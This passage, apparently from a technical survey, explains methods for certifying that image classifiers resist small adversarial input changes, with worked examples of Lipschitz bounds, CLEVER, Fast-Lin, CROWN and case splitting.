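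At (1, 2), the steep region begins at the input, so every ball around the input contains part of that region. The local constant therefore equals the global one, and the global certificate is exact at this input.

The 2017 theorem does not cover this function because the function has kinks at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$. In 2018, Weng and colleagues used one-sided slopes to extend the guarantee to ReLU networks, which have the same kinds of kinks. The values in the table are valid because of this extension.

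### Bounding the local constant for one hidden layer

The theorem reduces certification to finding $L_{cj}(x,R)$, but that is itself a maximum over infinitely many points. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it for ℓ2 changes and networks with one hidden layer. In place of the ReLU they used the softplus function,

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{10}\ln(1+e^{10z}),$$

which is smooth and never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.07. Its slope $\sigma'(z) = 1/(1+e^{-10z})$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, so it acts like a dimmer where the ReLU has an on-off switch.

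Let hidden neuron $r$ have input weights $u_r$, and let $v_r$ be the difference between the weights with which it feeds the winner's score and the rival's. The squared length of the gradient at a point $y$ is then a sum over all pairs of neurons,

$$\|\nabla g(y)\|_2^2 \;=\; \sum_{r,m}\beta_{rm}\ \sigma'(\langle u_r,y\rangle)\,\sigma'(\langle u_m,y\rangle), \qquad \beta_{rm} = v_r v_m\langle u_r,u_m\rangle .$$

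Only the slopes $\sigma'$ depend on $y$. When $y$ moves within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the input to neuron $r$ changes by at most $R\|u_r\|_2$. Its slope therefore stays between a lowest value $s_r^-$ and a highest value $s_r^+$, which are the slopes at the two ends of that range. Using the highest values wherever $\beta_{rm}$ is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative gives

$$L_{cj}(x,R)^2 \;\le\; \sum_{r,m}\Big[\max(\beta_{rm},0)\,s_r^+s_m^+ + \min(\beta_{rm},0)\,s_r^-s_m^-\Big].$$

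Suppose a neuron's input is −1 at $x$ and its weight vector has length 1. In a ball of radius 0.5 around $x$, the input stays below −0.5, so the slope never exceeds 0.007 and the neuron contributes almost nothing to the sum. The product bound doesn't use this limit on the input, so it has to cover the case where the neuron is fully on.

At $R = 0$ the formula gives the exact length of the gradient. It loosens as the ball grows because each neuron belongs to many pairs, and the formula may treat a neuron as nearly on in one pair and nearly off in another, although no single input could make it both. For large $R$ the result can exceed the product bound. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the larger of the two certified radii.

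The calculation also takes more computation than the product bound, which needs one constant per pair of classes for all inputs. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, it sums over about a million pairs of neurons for every input, every rival class and every $R$ tested in the binary search.

### The Cross-Lipschitz regularizer

The certified radius grows when the lead is larger or the slope is smaller. Ordinary training already works on the lead. The standard loss function for classifiers, cross-entropy, equals

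$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{\,f_k(x)-f_y(x)}\Big)$$

for an input with true class $y$, so it falls as the true class pulls ahead of the others. To act on the slope too, Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regularizer:

$$\Omega(f) \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i}\ \Big(\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\big\|\nabla (f_j-f_k)(x_i)\big\|_2^2\Big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the training inputs and $K$ is the number of classes. Training minimizes the average loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$, and the number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

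Adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the penalty. Hein and Andriushchenko regard this as the main difference from Parseval networks, another 2017 method, which limits the network's global Lipschitz constant and so also restricts changes shared by all the scores. Halving every score halves both the lead and the slope, so the certified radius stays the same, but the penalty drops to a quarter. Only the cross-entropy loss, which favours large leads, counteracts this way of reducing the penalty.

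The penalty measures slopes only at the training inputs, while the theorem uses the largest slope in a whole ball, so a network could have a low penalty and still be steep a short distance away. One reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko reported finding adversarial examples even where the gradient was small, and wondered whether ℓp norms fail to capture visual similarity. They may, but a small gradient at the input alone does not rule out adversarial examples nearby. For example, the earlier one-dimensional lead $2 - 3\max(0,\,x-1)$ has zero gradient at $x = 0$ and still reaches zero at $x = 5/3$.

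The same reviewer pointed out that penalizing derivatives was already a well-known way to regularize neural networks. The choice of derivative was new, and it came from the denominator of a certificate.

### Measurements on networks

Hein and Andriushchenko also needed an attack to find out how loose their certificates were. Their attack replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at $x$ and finds the shortest change that closes the gap between the class scores while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

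For ℓ2 this means moving against the gradient and stopping each pixel at its limit. Take the weight difference (3, 4) and margin 2 again, with the input at (0.1, 0.5). Without limits, the shortest change is (−0.24, −0.32), with length 0.4. But the first coordinate can fall by only 0.1, which removes 0.3 of the margin. The second coordinate must fall by 0.425 to remove the other 1.7, so the shortest permitted change has length 0.437. Sorting the pixels by when they reach their limits lets the calculation run in time proportional to $d\log d$.

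A real network is not linear, so a second binary search adjusts the size of the step until the step reaches the decision boundary. The attack uses only one linear approximation, so a more thorough search could find shorter changes.

Hein and Andriushchenko trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network with no regularizer, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (which disables random neurons during training) or the new regularizer. They first compared two certified radii at each test input, one from the global constant $\|w_c-w_j\|\,\|U\|$, where $U$ is the matrix of input weights, and one from the local formula. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one.

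| Regularizer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A value of 0.13 means that the local certificate was nearly eight times as large as the global one. The local certificate was larger for every regularizer on both datasets, but by widely varying amounts. On MNIST, it was only about 45% larger without a regularizer, but almost five times as large with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. This is expected, because the penalty flattens the network around the data but leaves it free to be steep elsewhere. Both constants are upper bounds, so the ratios reflect differences in how tight the two formulas are as well as the benefit of looking locally.

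Global Lipschitz constants performed poorly even for networks with a single hidden layer, so Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that they must be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. The AlexNet bounds in the previous section support this conclusion for networks trained without regard to the constant.

Next they tested whether the Cross-Lipschitz regularizer made networks more robust. They ran each combination on plain images, on images with random rotations and crops, and with adversarial training, which replaced half of every batch with adversarial examples. On MNIST the Cross-Lipschitz regularizer increased both the certified radii and the attack radii, with test error similar to or lower than that of the other regularizers. Adversarial training also increased both radii. Random rotations and crops did not, which surprised them.

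For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of length 1.2 to flip the network with weight decay and 1.1 to flip the one with dropout, and the altered images were still plainly 1s. It needed a change of 2.6 to flip the network with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, and the result looked like something between a 1 and an 8. The network labelled it an 8, which Hein and Andriushchenko considered correct.

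On CIFAR-10 with altered training images, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty did well on test error and attack radii, but its certified radii were not significantly better than those of the other regularizers. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that their simple network, which classified these photographs poorly, limited the method. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, dropout had clearly the best accuracy and attack radii similar to those of the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, but its certified radii were slightly smaller than those of weight decay and the Cross-Lipschitz penalty.

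They described the certified and attack radii of their networks as "not too far away" from each other. But the evidence that the penalty improves certificates comes mainly from MNIST. The reviewer quoted above found the experiments "not very insightful" because the models were so simple and the data so small.

### Kernel and Gaussian-process classifiers

Hein and Andriushchenko also applied the theorem to kernel classifiers, a family that includes support vector machines. With a Gaussian kernel, each training input $x_r$ contributes a smooth bump to every score, and the score is a weighted sum of the bumps:

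$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n}\alpha_{jr}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_r\|_2^2}.$$

The squared gradient of the winner's lead is again a sum over pairs, this time pairs of training inputs. Apart from its weights, each term contains an inner product $\langle y-x_r,\,y-x_s\rangle$ and two exponentials. Substituting $y = x+h$ turns the inner product into

$$\langle x-x_r,\,x-x_s\rangle + \langle h,\,2x-x_r-x_s\rangle + \|h\|_2^2 .$$

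Its maximum over the ball occurs when $h$ has length $R$ and points along $2x-x_r-x_s$. Its minimum occurs when $h$ points in the opposite direction and has length $R$ or half the length of $2x-x_r-x_s$, whichever is shorter. Similar formulas give the maximum and minimum of the exponentials. The bound takes the worst combination for each pair and adds up the results.

This bound is valid but pessimistic, because it evaluates each pair's term at its own worst point in the ball. For example, one term might rise from 0 to 1 as $y$ crosses the ball while another falls from 1 to 0, so that their sum is 1 everywhere. Adding their separate maxima gives 2. The 60,000 training images of MNIST form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, each of which can inflate the total. The certificate also took so much computation that Hein and Andriushchenko could evaluate it only for the best setting of each method.

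The conference version of Hein and Andriushchenko reports the averages for MNIST in ℓ2. The last column is the ratio of the two averages, a rough measure of how tight the bound is.

| Regularizer | Test error | Attack radius | Certified radius | Certified ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Standard kernel penalty | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

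The attack radii are 33 to 69 times larger than the certified ones. A certified radius of 0.058 covers a change to a single pixel of at most about 15 brightness steps out of 255. The Cross-Lipschitz classifier resisted the attack best, but the one with the standard penalty had the largest certified radius. Neither bounds this loose nor a single attack can establish which classifier is more robust. Hein and Andriushchenko attributed the weak guarantees to the term-by-term bound and left a better one to future work.

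Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) gave a related bound in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. A Gaussian-process classifier is a probabilistic relative of the kernel classifier, and its average prediction is the same kind of weighted sum of bumps. The 2017 theorem gives a radius for one input, which must be recomputed for each new one, whereas Smith and colleagues sought a guarantee that holds for all permitted inputs, including unseen ones.

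No useful guarantee of that kind can cover every change of label, since some inputs lie right next to the decision boundary. They therefore considered only changes that turn a confident classification into a confident one for the opposite class. They counted a classification as confident if its output was below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of outputs on the training data. They measured a change by the number of coordinates it alters, regardless of how much each one changes, because they expected a real attacker to control only a small part of the input, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign.

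The algorithm cuts the input space into slices along one coordinate at a time. It bounds how much each training point's bump can add to the output as the coordinate moves from one slice to another, then bounds the sum over all training points to limit how far that coordinate alone can push the output. Adding these limits, largest first, until the total reaches the gap between the two percentiles gives a lower bound on the number of coordinates an attacker must change.

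In a test with three coordinates, the gap was 3.97, and the algorithm proved that changing two coordinates could raise the output by at most 3.94. An attacker therefore had to change all three to flip the decision. The largest rise from a million random changes to two coordinates was 3.49, so the bound was at most 13% too high.

With 100 training points from 8 × 8 images of the digits 3 and 5, the classifier was more than 80% accurate, and the bound guaranteed that an attacker must change at least three pixels to flip its decision. Logistic regression, a linear method, had about 70% accuracy and a bound of two pixels. On full-size MNIST images of two digits, an attacker had to change dozens of pixels in some settings.

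This bound also loosens as the number of training points grows. Smith and colleagues avoided this by summarizing the training data with a few representative points (four in the full-size test).

### Deep networks and the claim to be first

Hein and Andriushchenko's technique works in principle for networks with more layers, but the amount of computation grows quickly because it must handle almost every path through the network separately. With one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, there are 1,024 paths from a given pixel to a given score. A second layer of the same size raises the number to about a million, and the formula sums over pairs of paths.

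Hein and Andriushchenko also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. Their attack needed input changes two to three times larger to flip these networks' decisions than with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. The networks have no certified radii, and the improvement was measured with only one attack. Hein and Andriushchenko named tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

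Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) did give lower bounds for deep networks in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, a paper at the same conference. For each common type of layer, they derived how much the layer's input must change to produce a given change in its output. They started from the change in the scores that would flip the label and worked backwards through the layers to find how much the image must change. The method handles fully connected layers, convolutions with ReLUs and max-pooling.

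The resulting radii were very small. One reviewer of *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* noted that the paper's adversarial examples were several orders of magnitude further from the original images than the bounds. The reviewer suggested that the bounds for the individual layers might be loose or the attack might be weak. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The reviewer asked for stronger attacks and for the ratio between the adversarial distance and the bound at each image. Smith and colleagues later attributed the gap to the bounds, which they described as many orders of magnitude smaller than the true smallest change.

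Hein and Andriushchenko added a formula that adapts to the slope around each input, together with a way to evaluate it, but only for kernel classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. They claimed to give the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, and their reviewer agreed as far as he or she knew, but the claim needs some qualification. Peck and colleagues published at the same meeting, and Reluplex, the exact solver from the same year, could also prove that no flip exists within a given distance of an input, though only for very small networks. Szegedy and colleagues had computed a global constant in 2013, which the short calculation in the previous section turns into a certificate.

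## From 2018: Local bounds for deep networks

In 2018 researchers extended Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound to deep networks in two ways. The first was to measure the slope of the winner's lead at many random points in the ball and extrapolate to the maximum slope. This works on very large networks, but it only estimates the bound and doesn't prove it. The second was to work out, neuron by neuron, what the network can do inside the ball. This proves a bound, but the bound gets looser or takes longer to compute as networks grow.

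### CLEVER: estimating the slope from samples

The CLEVER score (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that extended the theorem to ReLU networks. For an input and one rival class, the algorithm samples a batch of random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the input. It uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the winner's lead at each point and records the largest gradient norm in the batch. It then repeats this with many fresh batches.

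Every batch maximum is at most the true maximum, so simply taking the largest one would tend to underestimate it. CLEVER extrapolates with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. When a quantity has a finite upper limit and behaves regularly near it, the maxima of large batches approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution,

$$\Pr(\text{batch maximum}\le y)=\exp\Big[-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{s}\Big]\qquad\text{for } y<a .$$

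The distribution's upper limit is $a$, so when $a$, $b$ and $s$ are fitted to the recorded maxima, the fitted $a$ is an estimate of the steepest slope in the ball. The score for one rival is the smaller of $R$ and the lead divided by the fitted $a$. The score for any change of label is the minimum over all rivals.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports scores for a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers took 100 images, skipped those the network misclassified, and chose three rival classes for each. For each image and rival class, they computed 204,800 gradients, in 200 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives average ℓ2 scores next to the average attack radii. The last two columns are for networks that first simplify the image, which matters for a dispute described below.

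| Rival class | Attack radius | CLEVER | CLEVER ÷ attack | CLEVER, 3-bit colour | CLEVER, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest score | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.68 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Lowest score | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.68 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

No certificate of the time came anywhere near two thirds of the attack radius on a network of this size. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, the score was only 18% to 24% of the attack radius. In both cases the average score is below the average attack radius, as it should be for a lower bound, but the true minimal perturbation could be smaller than both the score and the attack radius.

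The same paper gives a second formula for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. Let $\gamma$ be the lead at the input, $b$ the length of its gradient there, and $a$ the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance inside the ball (the largest spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives). By Taylor's theorem, a change of length $r$ leaves a lead of at least $\gamma - br - \tfrac12ar^2$, which stays positive up to

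$$r=\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, $b=1$ and $a=2$, this gives a radius of 1. Under the same assumptions, the first-order theorem gives only 0.78 because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, while the new formula accounts for the slope increasing gradually. The radius is certified if $a$ is a proven bound that holds out to that distance. Weng and colleagues estimated $a$ by sampling, so their second-order score, like their first-order score, is only an estimate. The second-order score was larger for 82% of images when the rival class was the runner-up, but for only 24% when the rival was random.

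### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. It adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, fragile network, moving every pixel to the nearest of about 255 levels. The rounded images look the same, and the network is about as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. All the gradients CLEVER samples are therefore zero, and it returns its highest possible score.

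CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, which cannot have jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in a trillion of each pixel's range, the chance that any pixel lands on a ramp in 204,800 random versions of a 784-pixel image is about 1 in 6,000. The slope on the ramps is then a trillion times that of the original network.

He also pointed out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so every non-constant function they compute is a step function. A network can therefore have this problem even if nobody adds a rounding step, for example when a sigmoid neuron is so close to its maximum that its gradient rounds to zero. The network then gets a good score, and nothing warns the user about the problem.

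Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know what the network does to its input. If there is a rounding step, they can apply it in the forward direction and treat it as the identity when passing gradients back, a technique borrowed from research on attacks. CLEVER also uses the network's raw scores, before the conversion to probabilities that often flattens gradients. The last two columns of the table show a test of this approach. Reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, or compressing the image as a JPEG, masks the gradients, but the CLEVER scores fell instead of rising.

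This handles a masking step that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already acknowledged that such a user could remove the staircase and get a reasonable estimate. The substitution doesn't answer his point about masking that goes unnoticed. The substituted gradients also belong to a slightly different function from the one that classifies the images.

CLEVER would not be a certificate even if every gradient were exact. The slope at a sampled point cannot exceed the steepest slope in the ball, so sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, while a certificate requires an upper bound. To estimate the maximum from the samples, CLEVER has to assume that the sampled slopes behave regularly near it. Uniform sampling also rarely measures the slope close to the input, because in 784 dimensions 99.96% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. CLEVER may still be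 accurate in practice. Weng and colleagues reported, when they introduced their own certified methods the same year, that CLEVER came close to the exact minimal perturbation on networks small enough for Reluplex.

### A detector with an estimated constant

A more recent method has the same gap between estimate and proof. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, leave an existing classifier unchanged and add a test that refuses suspicious inputs. Suppose a change of ℓ2 length at most $\varepsilon$ turns a clean input $x$ into $\hat x$ and flips its label. The old winner led the new one by at least the margin $q(x)$, and now trails it by at least the new margin $q(\hat x)$. If the network's scores are $L$-Lipschitz, that gap can move by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, so

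$$q(\hat x)\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-q(x)\ \le\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon .$$

Refusing every input whose margin is at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$ therefore catches every such flip. With a proven $L$, this refusal is guaranteed, whereas a certified radius guarantees a stable label. On SortNet, a network with a known $L$, the detector caught every CIFAR-10 attack, but it also refused 10.5% of clean images at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon=1$.

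For ordinary pre-trained networks, the detector estimates the constant. It moves the input a short distance in a direction that lowers the margin and bases its estimate on the drop in margin per unit of distance. Because this ratio comes from a single pair of points, it is also only a lower bound on the true constant, and certification requires an upper bound.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim a certificate only when the estimate is at least

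$$L^*=\frac{q(\hat x)+q(x)}{\sqrt2\,\|\hat x-x\|_2}.$$

But $L^*$ depends on the clean input, which the detector does not have when a suspicious one arrives, so the condition can be checked only in experiments where the researchers made the attack themselves. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, the simpler of the two detectors rejected every attack tested, although the condition held for only 76% of them. It also rejected 29.5% of clean images. Attacks designed to get past the detectors succeeded in up to 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet, so the guarantee does not cover every input.

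### Proof by grid search

Samples can prove that the decision is constant on a ball when an upper bound $L$ on the slope is known. If every point in the ball is within $\rho$ of a grid point, and the lead exceeds $L\rho$ at every grid point, then the lead is positive throughout the ball. Wu, Wicker and colleagues used this idea in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) to approximate the minimal perturbation, which they call the maximum safe radius.

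The obstacle is the number of grid points, since 11 brightness levels per pixel give about $10^{816}$ possible MNIST images. Even that grid is coarse in ℓ2. An image that is off by 0.05 in each of its 784 pixels is 1.4 away from the nearest grid point, which is more than the change of 1.2 that some attacks in the previous section needed.

Wu and colleagues search the grid as a two-player game. The first player picks a feature (a group of pixels), and the second changes pixels within it by one step, until the label flips. When the players cooperate, the best play finds the nearest flip on the grid. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising moves followed by random ones, finds flips that give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. This bound falls over time. A* search explores partial changes in order of an optimistic estimate of their final length, which gives a lower bound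 that rises. In a second version of the game, the first player tries to prevent the flip. This version measures how much restricting an attacker to certain features would help.

Subtracting an allowance for the step size turns a lower bound for the grid into one for all images, provided the step is small enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues assume that such a constant exists and choose a fixed step. If they based that step on an estimate of the constant, the guarantee has the same weakness as CLEVER.

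### Bounding a small network neuron by neuron

The second answer of 2018 avoids sampling. Consider a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5),$$

and let the winner's lead over its only rival be $g=2+h_1-h_2+h_3$. At the input (1, 0) the hidden values are 1, 1 and 0, so the lead is 2. Can a change of at most 0.75 in each coordinate flip the label? The true answer is no, since the lead never falls below 0.5 in that range, but a verifier has to prove it.

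The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every neuron. Here $x_1$ lies between 0.25 and 1.75 and $x_2$ between −0.75 and 0.75. The input to each of the first two neurons therefore lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and the input to the third between −1.25 and 0.25. After the ReLUs, the lowest lead these ranges allow is $2+0-2.5+0=-0.5$, so the method fails to prove that the decision stays the same. This bound combines $h_1=0$ with $h_2=2.5$, but no single input produces both, because $h_1$ is 1 when $h_2$ is 2.5.

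Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues introduced, keeps track of such connections by replacing each neuron with straight lines. A neuron whose input is always positive or always negative is already linear inside the ball. For one whose input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The slope is 5/6 for the first two neurons and 1/6 for the third. To bound the lead from below, use the lower line for neurons that raise the lead and the upper line for the one that reduces it:

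$$g\ \ge\ 2+\tfrac56(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac56(x_1-x_2+0.5)+\tfrac16(x_2-0.5)\ =\ 1.5+\tfrac{11}{6}x_2 .$$

The first coordinate cancels, as it does in the real network when both neurons are on. The lowest value is 0.125, at $x_2=-0.75$. This is positive, so no permitted change flips the label.

CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. CROWN chooses slope 1 if the neuron's range extends further on the positive side and slope 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the ReLU small. In the example $h_1$ gets slope 1 and $h_3$ gets slope 0, and

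$$g\ \ge\ 2+(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac56(x_1-x_2+0.5)\ \approx\ 1.583+0.167\,x_1+1.833\,x_2 .$$

This bound is a linear function, so the exact formula for linear classifiers gives its minimum. The bound equals 1.75 at the input, and the dual norm of its weights is 2, so the lead stays above $1.75-0.75\times2=0.25$. The same step works for any ℓp norm, whereas Reluplex handles ℓ∞ directly, needs an extension for ℓ1, and can't easily handle other norms.

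CROWN's rule does not always give the best slopes. With slope 5/6 for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_3$, the lower bound rises to 0.333. Later verifiers in the same family, such as α,β-CROWN, optimize the slopes.

### More layers and other activations

In a deeper network, the lines for each layer depend on the ranges of its neurons' inputs, so those ranges must be computed first. For the second layer, the method writes each neuron's input in terms of the first layer's outputs, replaces those outputs with their lines, and minimizes and maximizes the resulting linear function of the image. The same steps give the ranges for each later layer and finally bound the lead. Each layer requires a pass back to the input, so for layers of equal width the work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

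The reward is that connections between neurons survive from layer to layer. Consider layers that multiply two coordinates by

$$H=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with added constants that keep every ReLU on. Two such layers cancel out, so apart from the constants ten of them do nothing. Interval bounds nevertheless widen the range by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at every layer, which comes to 32 after ten. Linear bounds carry the expression back to the input, where the matrices cancel, and lose nothing. They lose accuracy only at neurons that could be on or off within the ball. But those losses widen the ranges of later neurons, more of which then become uncertain in turn.

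Zhang and colleagues also derived lines for smooth activations. The sigmoid and tanh functions bend downwards for positive inputs, so a tangent lies above the curve and a chord (the straight line between two points on it) lies below. For negative inputs, the tangent lies below and the chord above. If the input range includes zero, the upper line meets the curve at the left end of the range and is tangent to it on the positive side. The back-substitution then works as it does for the ReLU. CROWN can also use quadratic curves instead of lines.

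### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

A verifier of this kind only reports whether it can prove that the label is stable within one given distance. Repeating the test by bisection gives a certified radius. In the example, CROWN succeeds at 0.5 and 0.75, fails at 0.875, succeeds at 0.8125 and fails at 0.84375. After these five runs the certified radius is 0.8125, and more runs bring it arbitrarily close to 0.833, where the lower bound on the lead reaches zero. The neuron ranges change with the distance, so each run must recompute all the lines.

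Only a successful verification establishes a lower bound, because a failure may just mean that the lines are too loose. With a complete verifier, the same search converges to the minimal perturbation, as it did for Carlini and colleagues.

### Bounds on the gradient itself

The neuron ranges can also supply what the 2017 theorem asks for, a proven bound on the slope within the ball. Fast-Lip, the companion to Fast-Lin, does this. The slope $s_r$ of a ReLU is 1 if its input is positive throughout the ball, 0 if it is negative throughout, and otherwise somewhere between. In the example the gradient of the lead is

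$$(s_1-s_2,\ \ s_1+s_2+s_3).$$

Up to a radius of 0.5, the first two neurons stay on and the third stays off, so the gradient is (0, 2). Beyond that, all three are uncertain. Bounding the gradient's two entries separately gives 1 and 3, so the dual norm is at most 4. Dividing the lead of 2 by 4 gives a certified radius of 0.5. Bounding the entries separately has the same flaw as interval bounds, because the first entry reaches 1 only when one of the first two neurons is off, and then the second entry cannot be 3.

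RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) gets tighter bounds in deep networks by working through the layers recursively and using the signs of gradient entries where they are known. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the gradient calculation as a network and applies linear bounds to it.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) computed the exact local constant with LipMIP. This method assigns a 0-or-1 variable to each uncertain ReLU and uses an integer-programming solver to find the steepest combination that some input in the ball can produce. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain neurons. At a kink, where the gradient is undefined, Luo and colleagues, citing Jordan and Dimakis, use the limits of gradients at nearby points and the averages of those limits. This is necessary because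 backpropagation can give a wrong value at a kink. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has slope 1, but software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a slope of 0 at $x=0$.

In the example, the exact local constant is 3 for any radius above 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 2/3. CROWN certifies a larger radius, 0.833, even though it is an approximation. The slope of 3 occurs only where $x_2$ is above 0.5, and the lead there is higher than at the input. The Lipschitz certificate applies this slope to the whole ball, while CROWN bounds the lead directly.

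### The limit of treating neurons separately

For one ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign, the tightest convex description of its input and output is a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. A linear program can minimize the lead over the triangles of all the neurons at once. In the example, the minimum at a distance of 0.75 is 0.333, the same as with the best choice of slopes, so no other choice of lines can do better. The minimum occurs at the point (0.75, −0.75), where the triangle allows $h_2$ to be 1.667 although its true value there is 1.5.

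*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* tested this limit on trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly. The gap between the certificates and the attacks hardly narrowed, so better lines alone would not have made those certificates tight.

Splitting a neuron into cases overcomes the barrier. If $h_2$ is on, it equals $x_1-x_2$, and since $h_1$ is at least $x_1+x_2$, the lead is at least $2+2x_2$, which is at least 0.5 within a distance of 0.75. If $h_2$ is off, the lead is at least 2. The two cases cover every input, so the lead within that distance is at least 0.5, which is the true minimum. The same split at other distances proves that the minimal perturbation is exactly 1.

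| Method | Certified ℓ∞ radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.333 |
| Interval bounds | 0.5 |
| Gradient bounded entry by entry (Fast-Lip) | 0.5 |
| Exact local Lipschitz constant (LipMIP) | 0.667 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.790 |
| CROWN | 0.833 |
| Best possible lines for single neurons | 0.890 |
| Splitting $h_2$ into two cases | 1.0 (exact) |

One split was enough here, but $k$ uncertain neurons can require up to $2^k$ cases. Complete verifiers such as Reluplex split only when they have to, but Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can still take a few hours on one input to a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound each case with lines and split further only where the bound fails.

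### How close the bounds come on trained networks

On small networks, where Reluplex could compute the exact minimal perturbations, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were between a third and a half of the exact values. Their methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. They found the product bound to be far weaker, close to zero for deep networks.

For larger networks they had no exact values, so they compared their radii with those from linear programming. The radii differed by at most 35%, and usually by about 10%, while the new methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster. They certified inputs to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds on one processor core. But both approaches relax each neuron separately, so their radii could agree and still be far below the minimal perturbation.

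CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's with a similar amount of computation. A 26% gain would raise a radius that was a third of the true distance to only 42% of that distance.

Weng and colleagues proved the hardness theorem from the first section by reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every item. The ℓ1 norm suits this problem because it adds up the changes to the coordinates, so the size of a change can count the sets chosen. For a network with 10,000 neurons, the factor of $0.99\ln n$ is about 9. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time cannot guarantee this factor. The measured factor of two to three is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst case.

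Eight years later, numerical Lipschitz bounds still fail on large networks trained in the ordinary way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call them vacuous on standard pre-trained classifiers. They say the best certificates against ℓ2 changes come from networks built to have a small, known Lipschitz constant and from classifiers that average over random noise.

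## From 2018: Layers with a known Lipschitz constant

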